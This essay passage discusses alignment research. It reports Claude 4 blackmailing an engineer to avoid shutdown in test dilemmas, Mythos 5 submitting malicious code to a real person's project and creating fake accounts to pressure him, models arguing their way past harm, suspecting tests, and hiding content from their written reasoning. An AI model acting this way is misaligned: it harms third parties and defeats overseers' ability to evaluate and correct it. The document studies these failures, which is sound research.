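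Two of the largest teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to break models down into components and explain how these work together. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the need for partial answers has become more urgent.

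One reason for the urgency is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written explanations reveal less about how they reached an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what led to a particular action. They can sometimes find out without explaining the whole model.

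Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary language, and the company now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind. A translation is much easier to read than a diagram of neurons, but a trained model produces it, so it may be convincing and still be wrong. Researchers still have to check it as they checked the Othello probes, by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

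## Rewarding good conduct and rewarding a grasp of its reasons

Alignment is the effort to make AI models act as their developers intend. Developers can't score a model's motives, so they score what it writes and does, often by asking people which response they prefer.

Suppose a man asks for help getting into his wife's email, and two models refuse. The first refuses because his wife hasn't agreed. The second refuses because it has learned that raters dislike replies about other people's passwords. Both get the same reward. If the man then explains that his wife has forgotten her password and is sitting beside him asking for help, the first model helps and the second still refuses. The second model may also help with an equally serious invasion of privacy that doesn't involve passwords.

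More ratings won't necessarily fix this, because raters make mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 situations the raters prefer the right act 950 times and a wrong one 50 times, perhaps because the wrong one is flattering or they can't see the harm it does. A model that always acts rightly wins approval 950 times, while a model that always chooses the act it correctly predicts raters will prefer wins approval 1,000 times. In the 50 situations where the two differ, the reward goes to the model that has learned what raters approve of.

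### Good conduct that stopped at conversation

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, are an early example of AI behaving well in situations like those in its training but not always in others. In one of Anthropic's fictional test dilemmas, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed him, as did other companies' models.

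*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mostly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots but didn't carry over to agents. The researchers think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned more about how a character called Claude behaves than about how an AI ought to behave.

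They also considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills. Further reinforcement learning made it rarer, which is evidence against both explanations.

### Training on the reasons

Anthropic has since put more weight on explanation. Its earlier constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave, was a list of separate principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains most of its rules, and Anthropic wants the model to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself. Anthropic argues that to use good judgement in new situations, a model needs to know why it should behave in a certain way.

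Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea on Claude Sonnet 4. They generated dilemmas similar to the test, each offering the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained the model on responses that rejected the unethical option. The responses in a second data set avoided the unethical options equally well but also discussed the ethics of the situation. To get these, the researchers added an instruction about values when they generated the responses and removed it before training. In a third data set, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

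| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful acts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last column averages three tests, which offer the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. When the researchers used the model that scores human approval to choose training responses, the results were worse than 15%. They think its scores were a poor measure of conduct in these unfamiliar situations.

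Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which were about blackmail. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution's content also behaved better, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed it and not just memorised it. But models trained on more documents would tend to improve on both measures anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that knowing the content improved their conduct.

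In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly how reasons can affect what a model learns from examples. They wrote two documents that justified the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, one by appealing to affordability and the other to American culture. They trained two copies of a small language model, each on texts discussing a different document, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability texts went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese conversations fitted either value, just as the single-digit products fitted both multiplication and countless wrong formulas, and the earlier texts determined which value each copy generalised.

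The same team compared their method with deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024 that trains a model to reason about a developer's written policy before it answers. The team wrote a policy on self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They did all the fine-tuning on short conversations, then tested the model as an email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data.

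| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Texts about the policy, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row covers only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. OpenAI's method continues with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how the full method would have performed.

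### Understanding or wider coverage

These gains might come from a grasp of reasons, or from training data that cover more of the situations a model could meet. Coverage can't explain the drop from 15% to 3% in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, since the dilemmas were of the same kind and the AI behaved well in every example. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 examples in each data set and got similar results. The effect of the advice data also depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of harmful acts was 19%, close to the starting rate.

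So the reasoning mattered, but a model could benefit from it without understanding much. Training on examples that keep mentioning honesty, oversight and other people's interests makes a model more likely to mention them in a new dilemma, and a model that has mentioned them is less likely to then write a threat. That habit would be valuable and would transfer to new cases, but it doesn't require the model to understand how the considerations depend on one another or what would make one of them stop applying.

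Other results suggest that broader coverage in training can improve conduct. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to training conversations where the tools were of no use. The descriptions taught the model nothing about ethics, but its conduct in the agent tests improved somewhat faster. Li and colleagues compared reasons with coverage directly. They wrote a five-rule policy and two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split the rules into many more specific ones. Both longer versions reduced harmful conduct.

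The explanations did help most with one kind of error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this error fell from 20% with the five bare rules to 12% with the specific rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and then to zero. We would expect this if the model had some grasp of what the rules were for, because it is harder to twist a rule when you understand its purpose.

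Enough examples can make up for missing explanations, at least on the test Li and colleagues used. They varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000. Models that had first trained on texts about the policy needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many examples for the same result. But at the top of the range, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero harmful acts without those texts, using only examples with written reasoning. A harder test might still show a difference between the two kinds of training.

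Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that training a model on dilemmas similar to a test can inflate its score. Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In situations far from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic released with the newer methods. The blackmail score overstated how well Sonnet 4.5 behaved in general, much as the scores in Koretz's school district overstated what students had learned.

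All these tests count harmful acts, so a model that refused to do anything would get a perfect score. A better test of whether a model grasps a reason is to change the fact the reason depends on and see whether the model's conduct changes too.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, ran a test of this kind after an accident. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it could also reach the real internet, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.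 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted.

The model had described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether it would have stopped if it had known better. They worked from the notes that a model keeps when its record of a long task grows too large:

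1. They took the notes from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.
3. In some runs the model carried on with the task, with a simulator standing in for the internet.
4. In others they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

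The model needed about four added statements, on average, before it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its conduct didn't change, even with all 16 statements in the notes, when it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If a model avoids an attack because it would hurt a real person, learning that the person is real should affect its conduct. Learning this changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct, while a direct prohibition changed its conduct most of the time. This pattern fits a model that follows the rules it is given but doesn't derive rules from the reasons behind them, at least during this kind of task. Anthropic had already adopted training on those reasons for its released models, so such training evidently hadn't been enough.

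Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The gap resembles potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. It could also be a failure to recall the principle, as with the people who solved the tumour problem only after a hint. A direct question about harm may be a similar hint. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm.

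But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 often did raise the question and then found reasons to dismiss it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file in his project written for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers have one. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but this remains a hypothesis because they didn't have access to the training.

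A developer who judged Mythos 5 by its answers to ethical questions would therefore have overestimated how well it behaves. AISI's researchers suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the weakness seen in Claude 4 persisted in a subtler form in Mythos 5, which had far more training as an agent.

### When a model suspects a test

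Later Anthropic models did much better. AISI ran models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that the task was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better detection of tests.

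AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a still higher figure. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model does harm in 10% of situations of a certain kind when it takes them to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see harm in

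4% × 10% = 0.4% of runs

or about one run in 250. If it suspects a test in only 1% of its ordinary work, the rate there will be 9.9%, about 25 times as high. Testers could look only at the runs without suspicion, but 300 runs would leave them with 12. Even if none of the 12 contained any harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. Those 12 might also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

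A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and it may behave just as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if a model did so, its suspicions would not affect the results. Anthropic's audits suggest that Mythos 5.2 falls short. In 43% of the transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked suspicion of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, so readers can't correct the other scores for the effect.

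Testers can't simply rely on a model to mention its suspicions either. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's December findings, says recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its whole environment is a simulation may see no reason to avoid an attack, because it thinks the attack can't hurt anyone. Mythos 5 justified the real attack this way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful on the real internet. The Mythos 5 result is harder to dismiss, because that model rarely suspected that its conduct was being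 tested and usually treated the services it was using as real.

### Understanding a value and holding it

A successful fraudster understands trust very well. He knows what makes people trust someone, what would make them stop, and why betrayal hurts them so much. He could pass an exam on the ethics of honesty, and his understanding helps him cheat.

Philosophers' accounts of understanding allow for someone who understands why an act is wrong and does it anyway. Hills's six abilities concern explaining a moral fact and drawing conclusions from it, so someone could have all six regarding why eating meat is wrong and still order a steak. In its constitution, Anthropic also separates motivation from understanding, since it wants Claude to have "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the wisdom to apply them. It also wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its rules and "ideally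 agree" with them, which treats agreement as a further step.

Internalists in moral philosophy would object that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least a little inclined to avoid it. On their view, Mythos 5 either didn't sincerely judge the attack to be harmful and wrong, or had an inclination too weak to affect what it did. The dispute affects what we should call a moral judgement, but on either view the stated judgement is a poor guide to the model's conduct.

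Training experiments also suggest that knowing what a document recommends and acting on it take partly separate training. Li and colleagues found that neither texts about the policy nor conversations alone came close to the results of using both. In the cheese experiment, models trained on the texts but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended value less strongly in new areas. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

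Suppose a developer could reward a real grasp of why people object to deception, rather than just signs of one. The model would be better at recognising unfamiliar forms of deception and advising people about them. It would also be better at predicting who would object to a particular lie and whether they would ever find out. Whether these abilities make the model safer depends on what it is trying to do. The developer would therefore still have to shape the model's motives, and could judge them only by its conduct and internal activity.

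A model's conduct is most informative when the model would benefit from doing wrong and only its values prevent it. Across AISI's 100 tasks, two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited the attack's harm or the limits of the task when it held back, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Such reasoning can be misleading, and Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test, but the two scores of zero support quite different expectations, because a model that stops only at obstacles will stop less often as it gets better at overcoming them.
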